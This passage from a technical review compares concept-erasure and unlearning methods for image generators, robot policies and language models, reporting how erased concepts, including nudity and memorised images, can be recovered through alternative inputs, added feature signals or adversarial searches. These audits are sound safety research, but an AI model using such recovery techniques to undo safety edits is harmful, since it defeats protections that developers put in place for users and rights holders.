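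They tested it by erasing celebrities. Each cell gives the share of pictures in which a face classifier recognised the erased people, then the share for 100 other celebrities:

| Edit | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4%, 97.5% | 97.1%, 97.5% | 99.2%, 97.5% | – |
| UCE | 2.5%, 90.9% | 38.9%, 88.3% | 58.7%, 76.8% | 2.1 seconds |
| SPEED, a later method that adds an offset | 3.2%, 96.5% | 4.0%, 95.1% | 5.2%, 92.7% | 5.0 seconds |
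| MACE, which fine-tunes the model | 1.9%, 96.7% | 3.8%, 93.2% | 8.0%, 91.6% | 30 minutes |
| Orthogonal Concept Erasure | 0.6%, 96.9% | 2.7%, 95.9% | 3.4%, 94.4% | 4.3 seconds |

UCE fails at this scale, and the rotation does best. SPEED comes close with an ordinary offset, although its time excludes some preparation. When Sun and colleagues combined the rotation with one-to-one replacements, 7.6 per cent of the erased celebrities and 91.4 per cent of the others remained recognisable, which is worse than SPEED on both measures. The looser objective therefore seems to matter at least as much as the rotation. An offset computed with the same objective would be a useful comparison.

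On five everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, the erased category appeared in 4.6 per cent of pictures on average after the rotation and 14.0 per cent after UCE. The other categories barely changed, at 98.7 per cent after the rotation and 98.5 per cent after UCE, compared with 98.7 per cent originally. On Flux, Sun and colleagues edited some of the embedding layers instead of cross-attention. In their example pictures, Mickey Mouse no longer appears, but Pikachu and Snoopy still do.

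### Switching concepts through the activations

The methods so far describe a concept by the text vector of its name. MidSteer describes it by its effect on the model's activations, so it also works in language models. Gaintseva and colleagues look for a change h′ = Ah + b to the activation h that disturbs activations as little as possible on average, subject to one condition:

Cov(h′, target present) = Cov(h, replacement present)

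The covariance, Cov, measures how the activation shifts when a concept is present. The condition means that, after the edit, activations respond to the target as they responded to the replacement before it.

Let s₁ and s₂ be the covariances for the target and the replacement. If the activations are first rescaled so that their components are uncorrelated and equally variable, the solution for one pair of concepts is

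A = I + (s₂ − s₁)s₁ᵀ / |s₁|²

and b keeps the average activation unchanged. Like UCE's offset, this combines a detector with a push. It measures how much of h points along s₁, removes that much, and adds the same amount along s₂. The target needs a nonzero s₁ at the chosen layer, since otherwise the detector has nothing to detect.

The simplest way to switch concepts by activation steering reflects h, replacing it with h − 2ssᵀh. A reflection works in both directions, so it also turns the replacement into the target. Gaintseva and colleagues showed this in SDXL by switching horses to motorcycles. The scores measure how well pictures match each concept according to CLIP:

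| Edit | Horse prompts: match to "horse" | Horse prompts: match to "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: match to "motorcycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 70.7 |
| Plain reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 52.9 |
| Reflection adjusted for covariance | 51.2 | 68.8 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 70.7 |

All three edits produced motorcycles in place of horses, but only MidSteer could still draw a motorcycle when prompted for one. It affected cows, pigs and dogs almost the same as the adjusted reflection did, so its advantage is mostly that it leaves the replacement unchanged. The formula explains this, because the detector does not respond to s₂ if s₂ is at right angles to s₁. If the two overlap, the edit shifts the replacement too.

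Results for abstract concepts were mixed. When Gaintseva and colleagues switched violence to peace at a high strength, the violence score fell from 99.6 to 6.0 and the peace score rose from 71.8 to 94.0. In Llama 2, switching toxicity to helpfulness cut the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 but left the helpfulness score at 0.117.

Like simpler steering steps, MidSteer can become a weight edit when it comes straight after a linear layer, because

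A(Wx + b₀) + b = (AW)x + (Ab₀ + b)

The editor stores AW as the new weights and Ab₀ + b as the new bias. This works only if the model applies the step directly to the layer's output, without first passing it through a non-linear function or adding another signal to it. The step must also be the same for every prompt, token and denoising round, so one fixed set of weights can't replace a program that steers only when a classifier flags a prompt.

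### Choosing the replacement

In UCE's offset, the replacement affects only the push, v\* − Wc, while the detector depends on the target and the preserved list. A replacement that halves the length of the push also halves every side effect in that layer. This favours a replacement close to the target, but not as close as a synonym, which would make the push almost zero and leave the concept in place.

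Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found much the same pattern by experiment. They took five groups of five related objects, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, and erased one object from each group, trying seven replacements. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but were the worst at removing the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best compromise was a closely related concept, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. With every replacement, most of the damage was to concepts in the target's group. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the original model already drew unreliably and almost any edit made worse.

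To avoid choosing by hand, Bui and colleagues developed Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for the replacement while fine-tuning the model. It looks for the replacement r that makes this sum as large as possible, and for the weights that make it as small as possible:

|ε′(c) − ε(r)|² + λ|ε′(r) − ε(r)|²

Here ε is the original model's noise prediction, ε′ is the edited model's, and λ sets the balance between the terms. A synonym of the target would make the first term small, so the search avoids it. The second term is large for the concepts that the edit disturbs most, which tend to be closely related to the target. The replacement can also be a mixture of several words. When the target was nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

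When Bui and colleagues erased five of the ten standard objects at once, AGE kept the others recognisable in 73.6 per cent of pictures, close to the original 78.0, while UCE with a fixed replacement kept them recognisable in only 23.4 per cent. UCE removed the targets completely, and AGE left them in 1.9 per cent of pictures. The gap in recognition of the other objects was much smaller when Zhang and colleagues erased one object at a time. It fell by 5.6 points with AGE and 6.7 with UCE, and AGE left slightly more of the target. Double projection reduced recognition by only 2.4 points, so how an edit protects other concepts may matter more than an elaborate search for the replacement, at least for a single target.

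*CoreUnlearn* (Zhao, Zhang and Yin, 2026) objects to predefined replacements, arguing that they are limited to what a text prompt can express and that a poor choice damages the model unnecessarily. Sending "church" to "barn" changes every feature on which the two differ, including those that have nothing to do with being a church.

Zhao and colleagues take the difference between the model's predictions for the target and for an empty prompt, and train a small network to split it into four components. To see which parts of the difference change, they vary the starting noise and, separately, disturb the text vector. They reason that the component representing the essence of a concept should stay the same when the noise changes but respond to changes in the text. They then fine-tune the cross-attention weights to push that component away from its original value, up to a set limit, while keeping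 the other three steady.

On single objects, CoreUnlearn left the target recognisable in 9.4 per cent of pictures. The other objects were recognisable in 87.8 per cent, down from 90.5 per cent before the edit. UCE left the target recognisable in only 1.9 per cent, but the figure for other objects fell to 76.8 per cent. The comparison puts UCE at a disadvantage, because its design relies on a list of concepts to preserve and every method was limited to an empty prompt for this purpose. On Stable Diffusion 2, CoreUnlearn performed about as well as an older method that fine-tunes the target towards a broader category. CoreUnlearn left 17.0 per cent of targets and 90.4 per cent of other objects recognisable, compared with 15.5 and 88.5 per cent for the older method.

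The objection is a good argument against careless replacements, but without a replacement the editor again can't decide what appears instead of a church. CoreUnlearn pushes one component away from where it was without specifying where it should go, so someone who wants a barn still has to name it as the replacement.

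## What happens to unrelated abilities?

Most preservation scores so far were measured on objects that have little in common with the target concept. According to *Beyond Text Prompts*, most existing benchmarks do little to test whether the model can still generate similar concepts.

### Close relatives of the target

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests for damage to concepts related to the erased one, where damage is most likely. Its benchmark, EraseBench, contains more than 100 concepts and pairs each target with its relatives. A cat is paired with animals that look similar, such as tigers, Van Gogh with painters who have a similar style, such as Cézanne, and a goldfish with other fish, such as koi. The set also includes familiar pairs, such as the sun and the moon. The team edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods and used CLIP to check what the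 pictures showed. Two of the methods, AdvUnlearn and Receler, train the model against adversarial prompts.

| Edit | Erased object recognised | Similar-looking objects recognised | Similar artists recognised | Other half of a pair recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
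| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE did the least damage, but this may be partly because it erased less, as it left the erased object in 42 per cent of pictures. The comparison is fairer for artists, where UCE and MACE left the erased style in about the same share of pictures (21 and 20 per cent), and UCE still preserved the styles of similar artists better than MACE did.

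Removing a concept made the model much worse at drawing sibling types, such as koi after the removal of goldfish. CLIP recognised the siblings in 92.1 per cent of the unedited model's pictures, but in only 66.9 per cent after MACE and 36.7 per cent after Receler. Removing one member of a pair such as the sun and the moon also damaged the other, although the members of such pairs often look quite different, so damage doesn't spread only between concepts that look alike.

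Saha and colleagues tested how damage to other concepts depends on their distance from the target. They used their 5,056 prompts on six edits of Stable Diffusion: UCE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, RECE (which also solves for its offset with a formula) and SPM (which trains a small adapter). Before the edits, CLIP detected the requested concept in 92 per cent of pictures of things the edits should have preserved. This fell to 67 per cent with UCE, 58 per cent with RECE and 53 to 55 per cent with the other four. The damage was greatest for concepts closest to the target. After the removal of "blue couch", for example, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

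These losses are far larger than those on the standard object test, where UCE barely affected the other nine classes. One reason is that Saha and colleagues count everything outside the target and its subtypes as something to preserve. If the target is "red car", the model should still be able to generate a blue car, which is much harder than preserving its ability to generate a golf ball.

The same edits also removed too little. As an earlier section reported, models edited to remove "vehicle" still drew cars. In seven of the eleven categories, including animals, food and furniture, every edited model still drew a member of the category in more than 80 per cent of pictures when the prompt named a subtype. (The paper's text says eight categories, but three of the six methods fell just below 80 per cent on electronics.) The edits worked better on kitchen and indoor items, where the figure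 was 57 to 66 per cent. Both kinds of failure could arise if an edit's effect depends on how similar a prompt's text vector is to the target's. "Blue chair" is probably very close to "blue couch", while "pizza" may be some distance from "food".

When a prompt names two objects, an edit that removes one can also shift its attributes to the other. Saha and colleagues used prompts such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", where the couch is the target, and checked whether the plant came out blue. Such mix-ups occurred in 35 per cent of the unedited model's pictures and in 52 to 61 per cent after the edits. In one example, an edit removed a wooden bench and the model drew a wooden bird. Attention maps show the influence of "wooden" moving from the bench to the bird. A test with one object per prompt would miss this, because the bird itself is still there.

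### Robot skills

Wang and colleagues audited a robot policy with about 1.4 billion weights that could perform ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer. They subtracted one skill's task vector at a time, then ran all ten tasks to measure both the target skill and the other nine.

At a strength of 1, the edit reduced the robot's success on the target task to at most 15 per cent for five of the ten skills, and the robot kept on average 58 per cent of its original success on the other tasks. Three skills resisted the edit, two of them with no loss at all. For the remaining two, the edit stopped the target skill but also ruined nearly all the others.

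Wang and colleagues then tuned the strength for the five skills that they could suppress. Their rule was to take the lowest strength at which the robot never completed the target task and, among the candidates, to prefer the one with the highest average success on other tasks. These are the results from new starting positions:

| Target skill, as numbered in the paper | Strength | Target successes | Share of other skills' success kept | Success on the worst-affected other skill |
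|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (opening the drawer) | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

No target skill came back, but every edit seriously harmed at least one other skill, and four edits each eliminated one. Wang and colleagues therefore call the suppression robust and its locality fragile. "Robust" applies only to these five skills, which they selected because subtraction worked on them.

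They also compared subtraction with trained removal, using the drawer skill. Average success on the other nine tasks was 93.3 per cent before any edit and 73.9 per cent after subtraction. Training that raised the error on the target while protecting the other skills left average success at 88.3 per cent with one method and 66.1 per cent with another. Training that only raised the error on the target reduced it to zero. Subtraction handled the drawer skill best, so this comparison probably overstates how well subtraction works on other skills.

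Subtraction preserved other skills less well in a different model and on other sets of tasks. In OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion weights, average success on the other tasks was 50.8 per cent. For the original policy, it was 5.8 and 11.7 per cent on two further sets of tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks in those two sets share more movements.

### Removing one language skill and keeping another

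In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove school mathematics from language models while keeping Python programming, and then the reverse. The four models had 2 to 70 billion weights. Their baseline was selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots used to delete neurons.

Pruning removed mathematical ability while preserving programming ability, but attempts to do the reverse produced nonsense, even with only 0.01 per cent of the neurons deleted. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the two skills share neurons. In the smallest model, they examined two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and brackets, and both also responded to numbers.

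Two neurons are a small sample, and sharing alone doesn't explain why pruning failed in only one direction. The ranking may also matter, because selective pruning ranks neurons by the ratio of their importance for the two skills. Suppose one neuron scores 50 for code and 5 for mathematics, and another scores 0.1 and 0.02. The ratios are 10 and 5, so pruning deletes the first neuron before the second, although mathematics depends far more on the first.

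Li and colleagues' own two methods act on signals while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Neuron Adjust shifts selected neurons from values typical of the target skill towards values typical of the skill to keep. Key Space Detection checks whether the signals for a query fall in a region typical of the target skill. If they do, it stops the answer and returns a message that the query is invalid. In most tests, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target skill by more than 80 per cent and on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10 per cent.

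That comparison doesn't fairly test editing weights against steering signals, because Key Space Detection works as a filter, and any query outside the region goes through the original model unchanged. Neuron Adjust is closer to an edit, and it also had side effects. When Li and colleagues used it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, performance in at least one other language also dropped significantly. They report the best of three runs for each experiment, which makes all the methods look somewhat better than a typical run would.

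### What each extra point of removal costs

Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, give a simple example of the trade-off between removing one ability and preserving others. For each of eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, they separately subtracted the task's vector from four image classifiers similar to CLIP. They then measured accuracy on the target task, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

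They compared this with a closed-form edit of their own. It records how fine-tuning changes the similarity between pictures and class names, solves for a matrix that reproduces the change, and builds the reverse of that change into the model's last layer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points:

| Edit | Strength | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
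| Task vector subtracted | 0.5 | 22.0 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 1.0 | 30.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 1.5 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 2.9 |
| Closed-form edit | 0.5 | 24.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Closed-form edit | 1.0 | 36.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Closed-form edit | 1.5 | 42.4 | 6.6 | 9.8 |

At a strength of 0.5, subtraction lowered the target-task score by about five points for each point lost on CIFAR-100. Raising the strength to 1 lowered the target score by another 8.1 points and the CIFAR-100 score by another 9.3. The next increase lowered the target score by only 5.6 more points and the CIFAR-100 score by another 9.2.

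Which edit looks safer depends on the test. Subtraction does less damage on ImageNet at every strength, but far more on CIFAR-100. Ilharco and colleagues' rule of keeping at least 95 per cent of the original ImageNet accuracy can therefore miss large losses on other tests. At a strength of 1, the models here kept about 98 per cent on average and would pass easily, but they lost 13.4 points on CIFAR-100.

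### Removing concepts one after another

A developer may receive requests to remove a second concept, then a third. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by removing three, six or all ten of the standard objects. Their own method trains the model to draw a broader category instead, such as a fish for a tench, and keeps changing which weights the training may alter. Each cell gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased objects, then the share for the remaining ones:

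| Edit | 3 objects removed | 6 objects removed |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 34.0%, 80.7% | 34.3%, 59.0% |
| SalUn | 42.6%, 87.2% | 27.8%, 79.3% |
| SPM | 44.3%, 89.8% | 55.0%, 95.5% |
| MACE | 79.7%, 89.5% | 80.8%, 97.3% |
| Sculpting Memory | 9.3%, 90.0% | 14.0%, 91.0% |

SPM and MACE seem to preserve more after six removals than after three because the remaining objects differ. There are seven in the first test and four in the second, and the four are evidently easier to recognise. The table has no row for the unedited model, but MACE removed so little that its scores can serve as a rough baseline. Against that baseline, the loss on other objects grew between the first test and the second from about 9 points to about 38 for ESD, from about 2 to 18 for SalUn, and from zero to about 6 for the new method.

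After all ten removals, no standard objects were left to test for side effects. A second version of ESD scored a perfect zero on the targets, but it produced only meaningless, noisy backgrounds.

*Sculpting Memory* also warns that training to remove a new concept can bring back an earlier one. Its method therefore trains each new version of the model to keep its predictions close to those of the previous version. The changing mask also helped, as the classifier still recognised the ten erased objects 17.5 per cent of the time with a fixed mask, compared with 8.4 per cent with the changing one.

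Repeated edits damaged robot skills even more. After Wang and colleagues subtracted the drawer skill, one other skill still had 100 per cent success. When they then subtracted a second skill, all four skills they tested fell to zero, including that one. They also tried subtracting several skills together, reducing the strength to keep the total size of the edit roughly constant. Subtracting two left the skills they wanted to keep at 10 per cent success, and subtracting three or more made the robot fail at everything, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the collapse.

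Erasing a concept's variants one at a time can still remove the concept more thoroughly. Saha and colleagues erased 63 variants of "couch", such as "red couch" and "large couch", and the models generated fewer couches when the variants were erased one by one than when they were erased all at once. That comparison didn't measure side effects. Kumar and colleagues found that removing styles in sequence did more damage than removing them together (see the previous section).

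### Causes of the damage

The evidence is clearest for excessive strength, because an experiment can vary strength alone. Park and Cho's figures show that as strength rises, damage to other abilities grows faster than suppression of the target. In the robot policy, a strength of 0.75 was enough to stop the drawer skill and left three other skills with an average success of about 75 per cent. A strength of 1 did not suppress the drawer skill any further and cut that average to 38 per cent. At 1.5, subtraction reduced success on every task to zero.

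There is also strong evidence from image models that an edit does more damage to concepts similar to the target. Saha and colleagues found that damage increased with closeness across all six edits, and Bui and colleagues found that most of the damage was within the target's own group. The side-effect ratio in the previous section gives a reason to expect this from a formula-based offset. Similarity explains the robot results less well. Wang and colleagues compared the directions of the skills' task vectors and found that the average cosine similarity was close to zero on every set of tasks, whether or not the other skills survived.

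The effect of shared weights is harder to test, because similar concepts probably use many of the same weights. The neurons that respond to both code and numbers are direct but limited evidence of sharing. At half strength, Park and Cho's closed-form edit, built from other models' fine-tuning, lowered CIFAR-100 scores by 2.8 to 3.7 points in models that describe a picture with 512 numbers, but by only 0.4 to 0.6 in models that use 1,024. Concepts may overlap more when a model has fewer numbers to represent them, although the smaller models were also weaker to begin with. The near-zero similarity between robot task vectors doesn't rule out sharing, because changes can be at right angles and still alter the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

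Errors can also accumulate. A robot's movement changes what its camera sees next, so a small mistake can lead to a larger one. Suppose a task takes 200 movements and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining it. The robot succeeds 82 per cent of the time. If an edit raises that chance to 1 per cent, success falls to 13 per cent, though each movement is almost as reliable as before. Wang and colleagues found that adding two skills' vectors wrecked the policy, yet raised the error on single predictions less than a subtraction that left the other skill working. Accumulating errors could explain this, but the error on single predictions could also be a poor measure for other reasons.

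The same process could operate across layers. The aphasia studies offer some support for this, since noise in LLaVA's first layer did much more harm than noise in its last. The process could also operate across denoising rounds, because each round starts from a picture that the edited model has already altered. The side-effect scores for image models come from finished pictures, so they can't be used to tell one large early error from many small ones. A direct test would use the edited weights in only some of the rounds and compare the results.

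### Which edits have faced the same test?

The same method's scores vary widely between studies. MACE left 8 per cent of erased celebrities recognisable in the test by Sun and colleagues, 15.6 per cent of erased objects in EraseBench, and about 80 per cent in *Sculpting Memory*. UCE left 1.9 per cent of erased objects recognisable in one study and 41.8 per cent in another. The studies used different concepts, prompts, settings and classifiers, so only comparisons within a study are useful for ranking methods.

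| Edits compared on the same model | Model | Study | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula-based offsets and trained edits | Stable Diffusion | Saha and colleagues; Amara and colleagues | No zeroing, noise or task vectors |
| Task vectors, a formula-based offset and a trained edit | Stable Diffusion | Pham and colleagues | No matching scores for other objects |
| Zeroing and replacement noise | Stable Diffusion | Zhang and colleagues | Effect of noise on other objects tested for one target only |
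| Task vectors, a closed-form edit and training to raise the error | Image classifiers | Park and Cho | The models don't generate anything |
| Task vectors and trained edits | Robot policy | Wang and colleagues | One target skill |
| Zeroing and run-time methods | Language models | Li, Sun and Weng | No other weight edit |

Chavhan and colleagues compared zeroing with trained edits on Stable Diffusion, but mostly on everyday captions and objects only distantly related to the target. None of these studies tests zeroing, noise, a task vector and a formula-based offset on one model with the same target and the same closely related concepts, so their results don't show which of the four does the least damage for a given amount of removal.

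## Is the concept gone from the weights, or only harder to reach?

When an edited model draws a barn instead of a church, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them but not from the word "church". Most of the removal scores so far are consistent with both outcomes, because they come from prompts that name the target.

The three weights from the first section, (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), show how an ability can survive an edit. Changing the first weight lowered the target's output from 1.9 to −0.5. But the input (0, −2, 3) still gives 1.9, because its first entry is zero and the first weight therefore has no effect. Zeroing that weight wouldn't change this output either. This matters only if another part of the network, or a user, can supply such an input.

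### Other routes to the same picture

Lu and colleagues call the two outcomes removal and avoidance. They tested seven edits of Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of which used zeroing or noise, on ten objects and three painting styles. Besides naming the target in a prompt, they searched for other inputs that might produce it. They also had each edited model finish pictures that the unedited model had started, taking over after 10 of the 50 denoising rounds. The first three columns of figures show how often a classifier recognised the target:

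| Edit | Target named | Other inputs | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x, which fine-tunes only cross-attention | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u, which fine-tunes other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vector subtracted | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
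| STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Training to make the target less likely | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x seem to work until the input changes. Both edit only cross-attention, so they can't have removed what the other layers contribute to drawing a church. The task vector did much better, consistent with Pham and colleagues' claim that it is robust. But when part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* was hidden, the model edited with a task vector still filled the gap with a recognisable version of the painting.

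The most resistant edits also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Some of what looks like removal may therefore be a general loss of drawing ability, and the results don't separate the two.

A search also depends on the skill of whoever runs it. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, tries to avoid this by measuring how hard one has to push the denoising process itself before two detectors both recognise the target. In theory, the smallest sufficient push has a size of −log P, where P is the probability that the model produces the target without any push. For a concept that appears in one picture in 1,000, that would be 6.9.

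The estimates don't fit that scale. For nudity after RECE, Zhu's estimate was 224.5, but a detector found nudity in 1.4 per cent of the pictures, which would correspond to about 4.3. Zhu therefore relies only on the ranking. In all 18 comparisons between two methods for the same concept, the method with the higher estimate produced the target less often. Only seven of those compared two weight edits, and the other 11 involved a run-time method that leaves the weights alone.

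In one audit, RECE's cost was on average 2.6 times UCE's for three objects, but in the other, Lu and colleagues still brought back most of RECE's targets with other inputs. An edited model can therefore be unlikely to produce a concept by default but still produce it readily when given the right input.

### An audit with sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder has to do this with only a few of its intermediate values, called features, active at a time. Applied to a model's activation h, it gives

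h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + constant

where each d is a fixed direction, each z measures how strongly that feature is active, and most of the z values are zero. Researchers use the tool because a single feature often responds to something recognisable, such as fur, while a single number in h usually mixes many things.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, trained sparse autoencoders on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, then applied them to edited versions to compare the same features in both. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the target, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene, and looked for features whose response to the target had weakened. They then supplied the edited model with a fixed signal built from about 30 of those features and checked whether the target came back. As a control, they used the same kind of signal on random features.

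The experiment covered 13 concepts and six edits, including UCE, MACE and both versions of ESD. None of the edits zeroed weights. In about a fifth of the candidate pictures, the prompt alone still produced the target. Of the 78 combinations of edit and concept, 67 had enough usable pictures for the main test, and the target returned in 40 of those 67. It returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of 39 for painting styles and copyrighted characters and logos. After UCE, for example, the detector found bicycles in every picture, cats in 76 per cent, nudity in 59 per cent and Van Gogh's style in 15 per cent. With the random signal, it found the target in at most 5 per cent of pictures for any concept edited with UCE.

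These figures are probably too high. The count of 40 includes every combination that succeeded under at least one of two ways of choosing where to intervene, which gave 22 and 37 on their own. Shi and colleagues had also seen some of the test results before they settled the design. When they fixed the method in advance and generated new pictures for cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none with the random signal, which is less than the 20-point gap they had required in the main test. Some of the apparent recoveries contained cat fur but no cat. On Flux, a similar test of double projection gave 11 detections in 48 pictures, compared with 8 with the random signal, a difference that chance could easily explain.

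Such a recovery doesn't show how much information about the target the edited model's weights retain, because the added signal comes from the original model and can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. It does show that the edited model can still turn a "cat" signal into a cat. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information remains, but the results fit the idea that cross-attention edits mostly cut the connection from the word. The target returned for 9 of the 13 concepts after UCE, but for only 5 after ESD-u, which changes other layers.

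Failing to bring a concept back doesn't prove that it is gone, because another method might succeed. A simpler signal, the average difference between activations with and without the target, restored painting styles in 37 per cent of pictures, compared with 24 per cent for the autoencoder's signal.

### Memorised images that survive pruning

*Finding DoRI*, published at ICML 2026, provides the clearest evidence that zeroing weights can hide something without removing it. The paper studies memorised images, copies of which are easy to recognise. It applies two pruning methods, NeMo and ConceptPrune's score, then tests whether each pruned model can still produce the images from their original prompts or from other inputs.

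| Images | Stable Diffusion 1.4: own prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4: other inputs | Stable Diffusion 2.0: own prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.0: other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, after NeMo | 20% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| Memorised, after ConceptPrune's score | 0% | 72% | 0% | 53% |
| Never memorised, no edit | 0% | 0 to 2% | – | – |

The last row shows that the same amount of searching produced almost none of the pictures that the model had never memorised. This suggests that the recovered pictures came from the weights rather than from the input, which is made of thousands of freely chosen numbers and might have carried them into the model. With about ten times as much searching, the model could reproduce the unmemorised pictures too, so requiring that no input can produce a picture is an impossible standard. A fairer standard is that a memorised picture should be no easier to produce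 with the edited model than one it never memorised.

Heavier pruning didn't solve the problem. When the researchers used ConceptPrune's score to zero 10 per cent of the weights searched instead of 1 per cent, this removed the images but made the model's other pictures much worse. NeMo still failed after they repeatedly extended its list of neurons.

### Is a memory stored in one place?

Pruning assumes that a small set of weights holds the memory. The case for this came partly from *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024), which found that different sets of memorised prompts led ConceptPrune's score to very similar weights. *Finding DoRI* disputes it with three kinds of evidence:

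- **Inputs.** The researchers started 100 searches for one image from random points. All 100 succeeded, and the inputs they found were scattered widely instead of gathering near the original prompt.
- **Activations.** Different inputs for the same image produced activations that differed about as much as those for different memorised images.
- **Weights.** ConceptPrune's score selected different weights depending on which input led to the image. In most layers, two such masks shared less than 60 per cent of the weights that appeared in either. NeMo's lists overlapped by about 60 per cent in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons.

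The two methods also give different results for the same image. NeMo found relevant neurons in only four of the seven layers it examined, while ConceptPrune's score selected weights in every layer it searched, including deep ones. This difference is weaker evidence against a fixed location than the variation within a single method, because the two methods search different kinds of layer and could never have selected the same weights.

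It doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result. A mask computed from many prompts averages out their differences, so two such masks can look alike even if masks for single inputs differ.

*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) provides new evidence for localisation. It found that memorised prompts have an unusually strong effect on a few attention heads in the first four cross-attention layers. Scaling down the three most affected heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, while scaling down three random heads reduced it moderately and the three least affected heads hardly at all. The full method weakens only the part of each selected head's signal that comes from the prompt. Applied to the first four layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut average similarity to the training images from 0.51 to 0.16, while the match between picture and prompt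 fell from 0.30 to 0.26. Applied to the other twelve layers, it reduced similarity less, to 0.22, and the match more, to 0.19.

Lian and colleagues changed signals at run time rather than weights, and their main tests used the known prompts. Their result therefore shows where a known prompt triggers the copying, which may not be where the model stores the picture. On this reading, the result is compatible with *Finding DoRI*, because blocking a few heads can close the usual route to a picture while leaving other routes open.

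*Finding DoRI* reports more success from training all of the model's weights against the inputs its searches had found. Afterwards, only 2 per cent of the images could still be recovered, and general picture quality didn't suffer. Training only small added matrices failed. These results support the paper's view that the memory is spread out, though changing every weight can work even if only some of them needed to change.

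*Finding DoRI* distinguishes removing a memorised image from removing a concept. Removing one memorised photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, including similar ones, while removing the concept "car" should stop it drawing any. The study's warning about testing only one prompt applies well to concepts, since Lu and colleagues found the same weakness in edits that remove objects and styles. Its evidence about where memorised images are stored applies less directly, because the study didn't test where the model stores a concept. A concept is also easier to rebuild from related material. A model with no memory of parachutes might still draw one from a description of fabric, cords and a person hanging in the air, but it could hardly reproduce a particular photograph that way.

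Zhang and colleagues, who reran ConceptPrune, partly restored objects that had been erased by zeroing weights. They used only the edited weights and raised the objects' average recognition from 8 to 54 per cent.

### What language models retain

Research on language models has reached similar conclusions, mostly by studying methods that train the model to forget instead of editing its weights directly. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the set it was supposed to forget. The paper then estimated how much of this information was present both before and after unlearning, and called it residual knowledge. Residual knowledge can be at most 1 bit here, because whether a text belongs to the set is a yes-or-no question.

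In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 0.41 bits of information remained after training that raised the model's error on the unwanted text, and 0.08 bits remained after RMU, the best of the five methods. A model retrained without the text had 0.002 bits. This comparison matters because a classifier that only recognised the subject of the text would also have worked on the retrained model.

The measure covers only whether a text was in the forgotten set, not what it said. A model could carry traces of having seen a document without being able to reproduce any of it. Still, the traces seem to matter in practice, since residual knowledge correlated with the success of two methods for restoring forgotten material, at 0.45 to 0.71 across three families of models.

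*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that imitated aphasia) investigates the mechanism by which an edit removes or suppresses a fact. Suppose some neurons add 5 to the score of a correct answer. An edit can remove the fact by cutting that 5 to 0, or suppress it by making other neurons contribute −5. The total is zero either way, but if the fact is only suppressed, anything that disturbs the suppressing neurons brings the answer back.

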